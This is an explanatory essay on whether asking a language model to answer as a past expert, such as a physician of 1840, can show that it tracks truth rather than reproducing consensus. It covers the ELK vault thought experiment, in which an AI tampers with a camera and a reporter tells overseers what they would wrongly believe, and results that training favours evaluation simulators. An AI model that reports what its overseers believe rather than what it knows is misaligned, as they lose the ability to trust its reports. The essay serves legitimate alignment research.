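# Why Asking a Language Model to Answer as a Past Expert Cannot Separate Truth from Consensus

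## What is being asked when a model is told to answer as a past expert?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text would continue. Users can ask it to answer in a role, such as a tax lawyer, a six-year-old child, or a physician of 1840. If asked as the physician what causes cholera, a present-day model will usually say foul air. Without a role, the same model will name a bacterium that spreads in contaminated water. This contrast suggests that the model distinguishes what people used to believe from what is true, so its ordinary answers may follow the truth and not just record what people say. Whether that inference works depends on how the model produces its answers and on what exactly each request asks for.

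### Where the past expert comes from

A language model learns its rules from data; nobody writes them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers pass very large amounts of data through a network of connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. In the second, post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The report gives the example of a model trained on enough 19th-century Romantic poetry, which can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. This training does not require the text to be true. A large collection of text will contain treatises by physicians who blamed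 disease on foul air as well as histories that explain why they were wrong, and the weights take up the patterns of both.

A prompt, the text a user supplies, changes what the model has to continue but leaves its weights as they were after training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a named or described person, for ten historical figures and five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. The Charles Darwin prompt placed him in Victorian England around 1882, described him as a "careful, evidence-driven naturalist", and instructed the model to show no knowledge of DNA or later science and never to mention being an AI. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model with freely available weights, about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its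 life, repeating each question five times for every persona. A second model, acting as judge, rated every answer as in character. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the historical characters were already available in the model as roles, and that the prompt mostly retrieves one. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with how prompting works, because a prompt that leaves the weights unchanged can only draw on what the model gained in training.

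### Two kinds of model behind one correct answer

A model that gives the right answer to a medical question could be a *truth-tracker* or a *human-belief simulator*. A truth-tracker's answers follow the evidence about the world, even when it contradicts common belief. A human-belief simulator's answers reproduce what some group of people believes or would say, whether or not it is true. The choice of group matters because it could be the physicians of 1840, the readers of a web forum or today's leading specialists.

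There are good reasons to take the simulator seriously. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, adds that post-training may not fix this, because a model that learns to write what human raters like may produce errors they cannot detect. Neither point shows that any particular model is a simulator. A real model could easily be a mixture, tracking the truth in arithmetic and repeating accepted opinion about diet. Both terms also describe a model's answers, not its internal workings, which researchers try to read with other methods such as truth probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones).

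The distinction goes back to a thought experiment about a burglar alarm in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system runs a vault that guards a diamond. Its predictor uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor still forecasts the misleading footage correctly, so its computation must somehow account for the tampering. The obvious remedy is to add a second component, the reporter, which has access to that computation and answers plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can train the reporter only on cases they understand well enough to label confidently, and they have to hope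 it will also answer honestly in other cases.

Two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video. Wherever people can tell what happened, the two give the same answers and get the same scores, so the training data favour neither. If the labellers sometimes err, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces their errors and the translator does not.

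The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only where people are fooled. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on the centre's contest for solutions to the problem, gives a minimal example. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The footage is the same in both worlds, so when asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

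A chatbot differs from the vault in two important ways. It has no separate component that reports what another has computed, and the beliefs it might reproduce are those of whole professions rather than of one person in front of a screen. The same reasoning about evidence still applies. Both kinds of model would agree with people on questions that people can settle, so this agreement cannot show which kind a model is.

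### What "tracking" means

The philosopher Robert Nozick defined the idea of tracking fairly exactly in his 1981 theory of knowledge. On this theory, a person knows a claim only if it is true, the person believes it, the person would not believe it if it were false, and the person would believe it if it were true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the name "truth-tracking" by the last two conditions, which require the belief to match the truth across situations close to the actual one, not just in the actual one.

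The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes an old case from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara. A thirsty traveller sees a mirage, takes it for water, walks to the spot and happens to find water under a rock. The traveller's belief was true, but the traveller would have held it even if the ground had been dry. A model that names the right cause of cholera only because physicians name it could be in a similar position, since it would repeat their answer even if they were wrong.

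Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's first conditional as a requirement on knowledge because it has awkward results. For instance, it implies that George knows he has hands but does not know that he is not a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since if he were such a victim, he would still believe that he was not. This objection matters little here, because the question is whether a model's answers depend on the facts, not whether the model has knowledge. The conditional describes that dependence well.

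The condition "if the fact were different" needs some care when the thing under test is a trained model. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to mean patterned support for getting things right, and observes that a model working from text alone has no live route to the world. It can inherit the effects of people's past corrections, but after training, a new fact cannot reach its output unless someone supplies a channel, such as a search tool. Supposing that the fact were different therefore means supposing a different history too. If cholera had spread in some other way, other people would have fallen ill, investigators would have recorded other things, the training text would have differed, and so would the weights.

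But physicians' opinions would also have changed along that route, so both the tracker and a simulator of well-informed physicians would pass the test. The two can be distinguished only if evidence and opinion can vary separately. For a given claim, let *E* be the evidence about it in the training text and *B* be what the relevant group believes. A truth-tracker's answer changes when *E* changes and *B* stays fixed, while a belief simulator's answer changes when *B* changes and *E* stays fixed. Expert opinion is itself some evidence, so a good tracker would give it weight. But where the rest of the evidence clearly outweighs that opinion, the tracker's answer follows the evidence and the simulator's does not.

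It is also not enough for answers to vary. Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The organisers replied that a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would then vary without depending on what happened in the room.

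### Why overturned beliefs look like a test

Nobody can rerun history with the evidence changed and expert opinion held fixed, but history seems to offer the next best thing in cases where the two diverged on their own. *Consensus* here means the view that most experts in a field hold at a given date. An *overturned belief* is a claim that was past consensus and that present consensus rejects, such as the theory that foul air causes cholera. On a question that is still open, present consensus is the firmest standard a tester has for marking answers, so a simulator of present experts would score perfectly. An overturned belief appears to supply an answer key that does not depend on the experts of the time.

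Christiano and colleagues considered a similar approach for the vault. A trusted person operates the machinery and tries to fool an observer, then labels the result, knowing what really happened. A reporter that reproduced the observer's opinion would score badly when the observer was fooled. The physician of 1840 is roughly in the observer's position, and later investigators are in the operator's. But Christiano and colleagues also found a flaw in their proposal. A reporter could get these cases right and still be simulating human judgement, if it simulated a better-informed person who thinks of every trick the operator might have used. This is possible because the operator was also human, as were the later investigators.

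To use overturned beliefs, a tester has to sort claims by whether present consensus holds them true and whether the person in the role would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues sort claims this way and name the four resulting groups. A claim's group depends on the era of the person in the role, as the claims about the Sun and the Earth show.

| | Accepted then | Rejected then |
|---|---|---|
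| **True by present consensus** | *Era-true*: species change through natural selection (Darwin, 1882) | *Era-disbelieved*: the Earth orbits the Sun (Aristotle) |
| **False by present consensus** | *Era-believed*: the luminiferous aether transmits light waves (Darwin, 1882) | *Era-false*: the Sun orbits the Earth (Darwin, 1882) |

The informative claims are the era-believed and the era-disbelieved, on which the past person and present consensus disagree. Era-true claims cannot distinguish the two, since everyone accepts them. Era-false claims serve as a control. If a model answering as Darwin accepted these as readily as it accepted the aether, it would only be acting ignorant, not reproducing a particular set of beliefs.

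One person's beliefs can differ from the consensus of their time. Darwin, for example, was surer of natural selection than many naturalists of his day, so there is reason to prefer an ordinary physician to a famous one when the subject is consensus. Some claims also fit none of the four groups. Darwin neither accepted nor rejected anything about DNA, and Sturgeon and colleagues put such modern facts in a separate category.

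To run the proposed test, we choose an era-believed claim, ask the model about it as a physician of 1840, ask again without the role, and compare the replies. The second reply is the *default answer*, what the model gives when nobody requests a persona or a date. If both replies accept the claim, the model has repeated an old error even without the role, which counts against the view that its default answers track the truth. If both reject it, the model has not adopted the physician's view of that claim. The hoped-for pattern is acceptance in the role and rejection outside it. That pattern would show that the weights hold both the old view and the new one, and that the prompt can select between them. Concluding that the default answer tracks the truth also requires assuming that a belief simulator would have answered differently.

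### Two requests that sound alike

"Answer as a physician of 1840" can mean *say what such a person believed* or *judge for yourself, from what was known then*. A persona prompt is a request for the first, while a *cutoff prompt*, an instruction to use only knowledge available before a stated date, is a request for the second.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives a clear example of a cutoff prompt. It tells the model to answer "using only knowledge that was publicly available before the year" in question, and to assume that it never learned anything later, even if the later facts now seem obvious. The prompt does not name a person or ask for the style of the period. If the cutoff is 2018 and the question is about the year of the Tokyo Olympics, the correct answer is 2020, the scheduled year, although the Games took place in 2021. The model has to draw a conclusion from restricted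 information rather than report somebody's opinion.

Prompts often combine a persona with an evidence cutoff. The Darwin prompt assigns a character and excludes science after 1882, so an answer may report Darwin's opinions, infer something from Victorian evidence, or mix the two. But personas and cutoffs set different standards of success. A reply to a persona prompt is right if it matches what the person believed, which a historian can check against letters and textbooks. "Foul air" is then the correct reply, and a perfect truth-tracker would give it, because what physicians believed in 1840 is itself a fact. A reply to a cutoff prompt is right if it is the best conclusion that the evidence of the time allowed. That conclusion will usually agree with past consensus, but it can differ in cases like childbed fever, where evidence against the accepted view was in print before the profession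 accepted it.

A competent truth-tracker and a competent belief simulator should therefore give the same reply to a persona prompt. They could differ on a cutoff prompt, because the tracker would depart from the period's consensus wherever the evidence available then already pointed elsewhere, while a simulator of the period's experts would keep to it. This makes the cutoff prompt more interesting, if a model can comply with it. It may not be able to, because its weights still contain everything that came after the cutoff. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models trained in the present may carry contemporary knowledge and assumptions into the past "however carefully prompted or tuned".

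## Why do a truth-tracker and a belief simulator give the same answers?

When a model blames cholera on foul air as a physician of 1840 and names a bacterium without the role, it shows the hoped-for pattern, but a belief simulator would show it too. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model's training text contained both the old belief and its correction.
2. In the role of a past expert, a truth-tracker and a belief simulator both report past consensus.
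3. Without a role, both report present consensus.
4. The tester's standard for what is true is itself present consensus.

If all four hold, a simulator is as likely as a tracker to give this pair of replies, so the replies are no reason to prefer either explanation.

### How each kind of model arrives at the two replies

If a model gives one answer as a past expert and a different one as itself, it must have learned both views from its training text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models fifteen roles whose beliefs contradict known facts, including a medieval physician, a Victorian who blames disease on foul air, and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy in placing the Earth at the centre. Every model answered about 100 questions for each role, once in the role and once as a helpful assistant. The role prompts described the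 character but did not state what the character believed about those facts. So when a model playing the astronomer denied that the Earth travels around the Sun, both the denial and its correct answer as an assistant came from its weights.

When asked to answer as a past physician, a truth-tracker and a belief simulator both report the old belief about cholera. The truth-tracker does so because what physicians thought is itself a fact, and the simulator does so because the prompt specifies whose opinions to reproduce. Neither has to work out what causes cholera to answer.

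The default answer doesn't distinguish the two either, even though the model now has to speak about cholera itself. A truth-tracker names the bacterium because the evidence in its training text supports that answer, and a simulator names it because doctors, textbooks and encyclopedias now do. The cause of cholera was a hard question for physicians in 1840, but it is easy for people today, whose opinions a simulator without a role is most likely to reproduce.

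*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. As long as the engineer is right, the model scores equally well by predicting whether the code works or by predicting what the engineer will say. These two policies give different labels only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. An overturned belief is like a fault that the engineer has since found and written up. It can no longer separate the two policies, because the engineer's opinion now includes the correction.

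Even the wording of a default answer may not distinguish a truth-tracker from a belief simulator. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, one model that von Klinski and colleagues tested replied that "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus" confirm the landing was real. A tracker could have given this answer because of the evidence, and a simulator because of the consensus.

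Friedl and colleagues also prove two theorems about the corresponding problem in training. In their setup, developers reward an agent (the model) whenever an evaluator judges its answer correct. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator, much as labelling errors favour the human simulator in the vault example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator when the method doesn't favour one optimal agent over another.

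The theorems apply only to agents that respond optimally to every change in their situation, which no real model does, and they do not show how often training produces a simulator. Training methods probably favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, and these could be trackers. Still, someone who tests a finished model by reading its replies to questions people can already answer faces the same difficulty as the developers.

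### The answer key

The default answer, that a bacterium causes cholera, is true as well as matching current opinion. But the tester has to establish which answers are true, and for overturned beliefs this usually means looking up what experts now accept.

Sturgeon and colleagues built their test items by having one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 120 statements per category for each persona and another, Claude Opus 4.7, audit them. Both models learned from present-day text. If they are belief simulators, the answer key records what people now believe, even if nearly all of it is also true.

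The way von Klinski and colleagues selected their questions adds to the circularity. They sampled five default answers to each question and discarded the question if the model's default answer disagreed with the accepted one. They also kept only questions on which all three models gave the accepted answer by default and contradicted it in the role. This made sense for testing lie detectors, which are probes that classify whether a model's own output is truthful. To test whether a detector can recover knowledge that a model contradicts in a role, they needed questions on which the model demonstrably had that knowledge. But because they removed the cases that didn't fit this pattern, their collection cannot show that default answers are usually true, or that models usually change their answers when they take on a role.

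Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe a similar problem with truth probes. A probe learns to predict the labels in its training data, and these match the truth only if the people who wrote them made no mistakes. Even with perfect labels, properties other than truth could fit the data just as well. Their examples include being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that had learned any of these would have done very well on the datasets they used.

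More careful labelling does not solve this, and may make it worse. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because their models were very likely to understand them. They acknowledge that such statements cannot separate truth from being "commonly believed". Tests that use past experts have the same problem. A tester who wants a reliable answer key will leave out any claim that specialists still dispute, but the evidence is most likely to contradict majority opinion on those claims. A tracker and a simulator therefore agree on the items that remain.

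A simulator of present experts would also score full marks on the answer key. That doesn't make the key wrong, and there is no serious doubt about what causes cholera.

### A calculation with illustrative numbers

The argument can also be put in terms of probability. Let *T* be the hypothesis that the model is a truth-tracker on some class of questions, such as the causes of disease, and let *S* be the hypothesis that it is a belief simulator on them. The hypotheses are restricted to one class because a model could track truth on some classes and simulate beliefs on others. Let *R* be the event that the model, answering as the physician, gives the period answer, "foul air".

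Under the likelihood principle, as Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* states it, evidence favours one of two mutually exclusive hypotheses over the other if and only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The period answer is therefore evidence for a tracker over a simulator only if a tracker is more likely to give it, however probable the answer is overall.

Suppose that a tester starts with no preference, so that *T* and *S* each have a probability of 0.5, and expects the period answer with a probability of 0.9 from either kind of model. The remaining 0.1 allows for lapses from the role. These numbers, like all those that follow, are only illustrative. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of *T* after the period answer is:

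P(*T* | *R*) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

The likelihood ratio, P(*R* | *T*) / P(*R* | *S*), is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the tester is exactly as uncertain as before. Adding the default answer does not help. If either kind of model names the bacterium with probability 0.95 after giving the period answer in the role, the pair of answers has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 under both hypotheses, and the ratio is still 1. Testing a hundred more overturned beliefs would not help either, because each would only multiply the ratio by 1.

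Any other starting value would also stay unchanged, so a tester who began at 0.8 in favour of the tracker, rather than 0.5, would end at 0.8. There may be good reasons to start that high. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, argues that in many contexts we should expect a system to track the truth in order to accomplish other goals. But the persona prompt adds nothing to this independent argument.

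The pair of replies seems informative because the tracker hypothesis makes it probable and because it counts against some alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* describes the theorem's central insight as being that data confirm a hypothesis whose truth makes them probable. For a simple example, suppose that a tracker and a simulator would each give the hoped-for pair with a probability of 0.9, while a third candidate, a muddled model that mixes up old and new beliefs, would give it with a probability of only 0.2. If the three hypotheses start at one third each, the test lowers the muddled model to 0.10 and raises both the tracker and the simulator to 0.45. The test has shown that the model can keep two periods apart, which is worth knowing, but the tracker hypothesis has become more probable only because the muddled model has become less so.

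### When the role slips

A model may not stay in character. When playing a physician of 1840, it might blame foul air but add that people should take care with their drinking water, or it might describe the bacterium outright. People naturally read this as a sign of what the model takes to be true, because a person who lets the truth slip while playing a character usually reveals what they think.

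The inference fails here because the simulator's weights also contain the modern view. The simulator has learned from a great deal of text that treats the foul-air theory as a mistake, and its portrayal of the physician could easily drift towards that text. Hindsight leakage is this influence of later knowledge on an answer meant to come from an earlier date, and it should occur in both kinds of model. In the calculation, we could divide the 0.1 for lapses into 0.07 for a mixed answer and 0.03 for a fully modern one. If these figures are the same for trackers and simulators, each kind of lapse also has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of *T* at 0.5.

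The tester therefore gets the consensus of 1840 if the persona prompt succeeds, and an answer influenced by hindsight if it fails. Either way, the tester does not learn what the model would have concluded from the evidence available at the time.

Rewording the prompt does not distinguish a truth-tracker from a belief simulator. As *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, a model can base its response on anything in the prompt or missing from it, so prompting alone cannot reveal what the model "really thinks". A tester might ask the physician to drop the pretence and say honestly what causes cholera. A simulator would then give the answer people usually give when asked to be honest, which today is the bacterium.

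### Could a tracker resist the role more?

The calculation's most vulnerable assumption is that the two likelihoods are equal. A truth-tracker may be harder to prompt into giving a false answer. Suppose it gives the period answer with a probability of 0.8, against 0.9 for a simulator. A period answer would then lower the probability of *T* from 0.5 to 0.47, and any other answer would raise it to 0.67. These shifts are small, but they could add up to strong evidence over many independent questions.

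It is unclear whether the difference would run in this direction. A tracker that answers "foul air" as the physician is portraying the physician correctly, so there is no obvious reason it would avoid that answer. A simulator may well avoid it, because most modern writing rejects the theory and post-training rewards the manner of a modern assistant. Lapses on different questions are also not independent. If a model tends to avoid role-play in general, that will affect all its answers, and a hundred lapses may be little more informative than one.

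Sturgeon and colleagues asked their prompted personas open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate how far the replies were in character, from 0 for a generic assistant to 100. The average was 59. It rose to about 87 when the researchers also trained the model further on 300 in-character answers per persona. The gap is more simply explained by the model's habit of answering like an assistant, which the training weakened, than by a tendency to avoid false answers, since many of the questions have no true answer.

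Before using resistance as evidence, researchers would have to measure it in models they already know to be truth-trackers or belief simulators, such as models they had trained to follow evidence or to copy a group's opinions. Friedl and colleagues similarly call for models with known hidden knowledge on which to test elicitation methods. Without such measurements, a tester has no basis for choosing 0.8 for the tracker and 0.9 for the simulator instead of the reverse.

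### Answer keys that rest on proof or measurement

Some answer keys don't depend on expert opinion. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and astronomers can look through a telescope. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet directly, about one degree from its calculated position. The claim that Neptune exists now rests on observation, so including it in an answer key is not circular.

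This objection is correct about the key, and it applies to cholera too, since anyone with a microscope can see the bacterium. But the rest of the argument still holds. A tracker will say that Neptune exists because Galle's observation is in the training text, and a simulator of present opinion will say the same because practically everyone who has heard of Neptune believes it. A better key makes the tester more certain that the default answer is correct, but it does not show whether the model gave that answer because of the evidence or because people agree on it.

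An answer key based on measurement is much more useful when nobody has made the measurement yet. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) concerns a task of this type, in which the outcome of an experiment decides which prediction is right. If a model beats the experts on results that were not in its training text, it cannot merely be reproducing their guesses, but it could still be simulating someone better informed, such as a reader who had absorbed far more of the literature than any specialist can.

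### What a cutoff prompt would add if it worked

A cutoff prompt calls for a judgement, so we can't assume that both kinds of model will return past consensus, at least on claims where the evidence was ahead of what the profession believed.

Cholera is such a case if we change the date. By the end of 1855, the London physician John Snow had published substantial evidence that the disease spreads through water, including a comparison of households supplied by different water companies. Most physicians still blamed foul air. A tracker that used only what was in print by then might well answer "water", while a simulator of the period's experts would probably answer "foul air". Suppose the probability of answering "water" is 0.6 for the tracker and 0.1 for the simulator. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and the answer "water" raises the probability of *T* from 0.5 to 0.86.

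But both kinds of model have also read text written after 1855. If the instruction fails to exclude it, both will answer "water" nearly every time, say with a probability of 0.95. Suppose the instruction works one time in five. A tracker's chance of answering "water" is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88, and a simulator's is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78, so the ratio shrinks to 1.13.

| Prompt and reply | Chance from a tracker | Chance from a simulator | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a tracker afterwards |
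|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: "foul air" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Persona: any other reply | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cutoff that always works: "water" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Cutoff that works one time in five: "water" | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

The objection therefore succeeds in principle, but its practical value depends on how well models can comply. There is reason to doubt that they comply reliably. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that such prompts often fail when later events bear on a question only indirectly, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) starts from the same weakness. If a model answers "water", a tester cannot tell from the answer whether it came from Snow's evidence or from the microbiology of the following decades.

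### Where present consensus is wrong

Experts have changed their minds before and will do so again. Scientific American recounts how Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation, around 1860, set off a dispute that ended with germ theory replacing earlier ideas about infectious disease. Some of what experts now agree on is presumably mistaken too, and the evidence against some of those claims may already be in print. On such a claim, a truth-tracker and a belief simulator would give different answers even without an assigned role.

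We do not know which claims these are. If a model rejects something that nearly all experts accept, the evidence may support its answer better than theirs, or the model may have made an error, and errors are much more common. A tester who grades by present consensus will mark both answers wrong. A physician in 1840 would likewise have marked wrong the correct answer that cholera spreads through water. A filter like that of von Klinski and colleagues, which discards questions where the default answer differs from the accepted one, would remove the cases that could distinguish a tracker from a simulator.

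Disputed questions may become usable as tests later. Researchers could record a model's answers to them today, keep the model unchanged, and grade the answers when better evidence arrives. This would be slow, and it would work only for claims whose evidence was already good enough when the model answered.

### Conditions for a test that could tell them apart

A test can work only if a tracker and a simulator are likely to give different answers and the tester can find out which answer is right. These two requirements lead to three conditions.

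The model must not have seen the correction, meaning the field's later acceptance that the old belief was wrong. Otherwise, a simulator can copy the correct answer from the people who accepted it. Telling the model to ignore the correction works only if it can do so completely, so it is safer if the training text doesn't contain the correction. Developers can ensure this by training a model only on text from before the correction. It is also true if the field hasn't yet corrected the belief.

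The model must also have enough evidence to work out the right answer, and that answer must differ from prevailing opinion. Without enough evidence, a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model fails to track truth. A perfect tracker that had read only what was available in 1840 might still blame foul air for cholera, because nobody had yet gathered the evidence that Snow would publish. Neptune would be a poor test because astronomers who studied the orbit of Uranus had already inferred that the planet was there, so a simulator of those astronomers would also have been right before Galle observed it.

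The answer key must not rest on the belief under test. It can come from a proof, a measurement or an experiment. Current consensus may be good enough for a model that has never encountered it, since the model cannot have copied it, but the key would still contain any mistakes that current experts make.

Even under these conditions, testing a single claim would not be enough. A model that answers "water" in 1855 might be relying on Snow's evidence, or it might tend to favor answers that dissent from the medical profession. Homeopaths also disagreed with the profession, and they were wrong. A tester would therefore need some claims on which the dissenters were right and others on which they were wrong, to see whether the model's answers match the evidence or the dissent.

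It is also hard to keep the correction out of the training text while leaving the evidence in. People who find strong evidence against an accepted belief usually say what they think it shows. Snow published his figures in a book that argued for his conclusion, so training text that includes the figures probably also includes the right answer, defended by one author and rejected by many others.

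## How does later knowledge enter the persona's answer?

A physician in 1840 could draw only on what people had written or told him by then, but a model playing that physician keeps what it learned from nearly two centuries of later text. This later knowledge can enter the answer by at least five routes. Some are obvious, such as when the answer mentions a bacterium discovered decades later. Others can be detected only from the model's selection of statements, because somebody in 1840 could have made each one.

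### Five routes

Later knowledge enters most obviously when the model recalls the later discovery. Even if the model doesn't name the discovery, its answer may still hint at it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens report that as many as 20% of outputs, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*". Nobody in 1914 could have written that sentence, because it requires knowing *x*.

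Recall of later events can also bias a forecast. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for how well models write as people of 1831 to 1930. In one question, the model must give the view of a US Army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Rifled guns did eventually replace smooth-bore ones, but in 1861 that was still in doubt. The answer scored 0.16 on a scale where genuine period passages average 0.9. The judging model gave no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues suspect that the quoted phrase broke their rule against knowing too much about the future.

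Later knowledge also enters, less visibly, through retrospective sources. Much of a model's training text about 1840 was written later, by authors who knew what had since been discovered. *Selections and Abstracts*, a medical digest from after the arrival of antiseptic methods, states that in 1795 the profession was "almost a unit" in blaming Providence for childbed fever, an often fatal illness of women who have just given birth. But *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing* names physicians who had already suspected infection or contagion, including John Burton in 1751 and John Leake in 1772. In 1823, a reviewer of two books on *Puerperal Fever*, the disease's medical name, wrote that in Scotland "all is discord" about its nature and treatment. A model trained mainly on accounts like the digest's will have learned a unanimity that the older texts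 do not show.

Later writers tend to write about the doctors whom science vindicated and leave out most of the others, including some who were eminent at the time. *The Baruch-Von Gyoery Discussion* (1904) is about a quarrel over whether Oliver Wendell Holmes or Ignaz Semmelweis deserved credit for discovering that childbed fever was infectious. Such quarrels add to what is written about Holmes and Semmelweis, but not about the doctors who opposed them. The same preference can influence which old books people reprint and scan, so even text from the period may be a skewed sample.

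The wording of a question can bring in later knowledge. "Was childbed fever contagious?" assumes today's meaning of "contagious". In *Puerperal Fever*, an address to the New York Academy of Medicine in 1857, Joseph M. Smith rejected contagion but held that a poisonous vapour, or miasm, could cling to the clothing of physicians and midwives and travel with them to the next patient. Most people today would call that contagion. A persona that answers "no" on Smith's behalf would therefore use the term as he did but misrepresent his view to a modern reader.

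Post-training is the fifth route. Developers reward answers that people find helpful and accurate, and by present standards an accurate answer about disease mentions hygiene and does not recommend bloodletting. A model may carry this habit into the role, adding a caution or a balanced summary that the physician would not have given. It is hard to tell from the answer alone which route the later knowledge took. Advice to wash one's hands could come from recall of the later discovery, from histories that celebrate handwashing, or from a general habit of giving safe advice. Training only on old text closes some of these routes but perhaps not all of them, since *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports leakage even after extensive filtering.

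### Childbed fever as physicians saw it in 1840

Physicians now attribute childbed fever to bacteria. According to *Louis Pasteur*, a historical article on his work, Victor Feltz and Léon Coze showed in 1869 that *Streptococcus* was present in a patient's blood. Nobody in 1840 could have named the organism, but evidence about how the disease spread had by then been in print for 45 years.

Alexander Gordon, a physician in Aberdeen, published his evidence in 1795, after an epidemic of childbed fever that lasted from December 1789 to March 1792. He wrote that once he heard which midwife or nurse would attend a woman, he could predict whether she would fall ill, and that he was right almost every time. If bad air over the whole town had been the cause, knowing who the midwife was should have helped him little.

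Many of Gordon's successors asked a different question, what the disease was inside the body, and they disagreed about the answer. In an older theory, the cause was suppression of the lochia, the discharge that follows birth. The London physician Robert Lee blamed inflammation of the womb. In 1831 a reviewer of his *Pathological and Practical Researches on Uterine Inflammation in Puerperal Women* noted the "greatest diversity of opinion" about the nature and treatment of such fevers, and summarised Lee's evidence. Lee had seen 112 cases in just over four years, and 40 of the women had died. He examined 34 of the bodies and found inflammation in or around the womb in every one. He offered this as evidence against the opinion, which he called "generally prevalent in this country", that these women had a specific fever that could arise without any local damage.

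Robert Ferguson, senior physician at London's General Lying-in Hospital, disagreed with Lee eight years later. An April 1839 review of his *Essays on the Most Important Diseases of Women* is a good guide to opinion just before 1840. Ferguson drew on 204 cases from twelve years. He distinguished four forms of the fever and traced them all to a "vitiation of the fluids". He argued that after a birth the inner surface of the womb resembled the stump of an amputated limb, and that noxious matter could enter the blood there. He cited experiments in which putting pus into the bloodstream of dogs had produced similar symptoms. He also thought the air in crowded hospitals was harmful, and his tables showed the most deaths in the coldest and dampest months and none in any July.

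Ferguson's theory can mislead a reader with hindsight because it looks modern. He thought that something harmful entered the blood through a wound, but this could be a poison produced in the patient's own womb, so his theory didn't require an organism or a doctor who carried anything. He was also answering rivals whom few people now associate with the disease. Ferdinand von Ritgen and most German writers on it blamed a disturbance of the processes by which the body recovers from pregnancy, while Marshall Hall connected the fever with irritation of the intestines.

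Physicians were also divided on contagion. *Bacteriological research and 'puerperal' fever*, a history of puerperal fever in colonial India, dates the debate over its spread to the late eighteenth century. Leake and Gordon thought the fever contagious, but Smith still denied this in 1857. Some observers combined explanations. An outbreak in the lying-in hospital at Halle in the winter of 1840 affected fourteen women, eight of whom died. A review of C. T. Litzmann's *The Nature, History, and Treatment of Childbed Fever* notes the cold season and an influenza epidemic, but also that the influence of contagion was "plainly traceable" in the three cases outside the hospital.

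None of these writers counted opinions, so we can't say what share of physicians believed in contagion, but their accounts give no sign of a settled consensus against it. In the test with overturned beliefs, a tester might well still list "childbed fever is not contagious" as something physicians of 1840 believed, and mark a persona wrong for doubting it. The answer key could then contain the same hindsight the tester hoped to detect in the model.

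### What the physician of 1840 had not yet read

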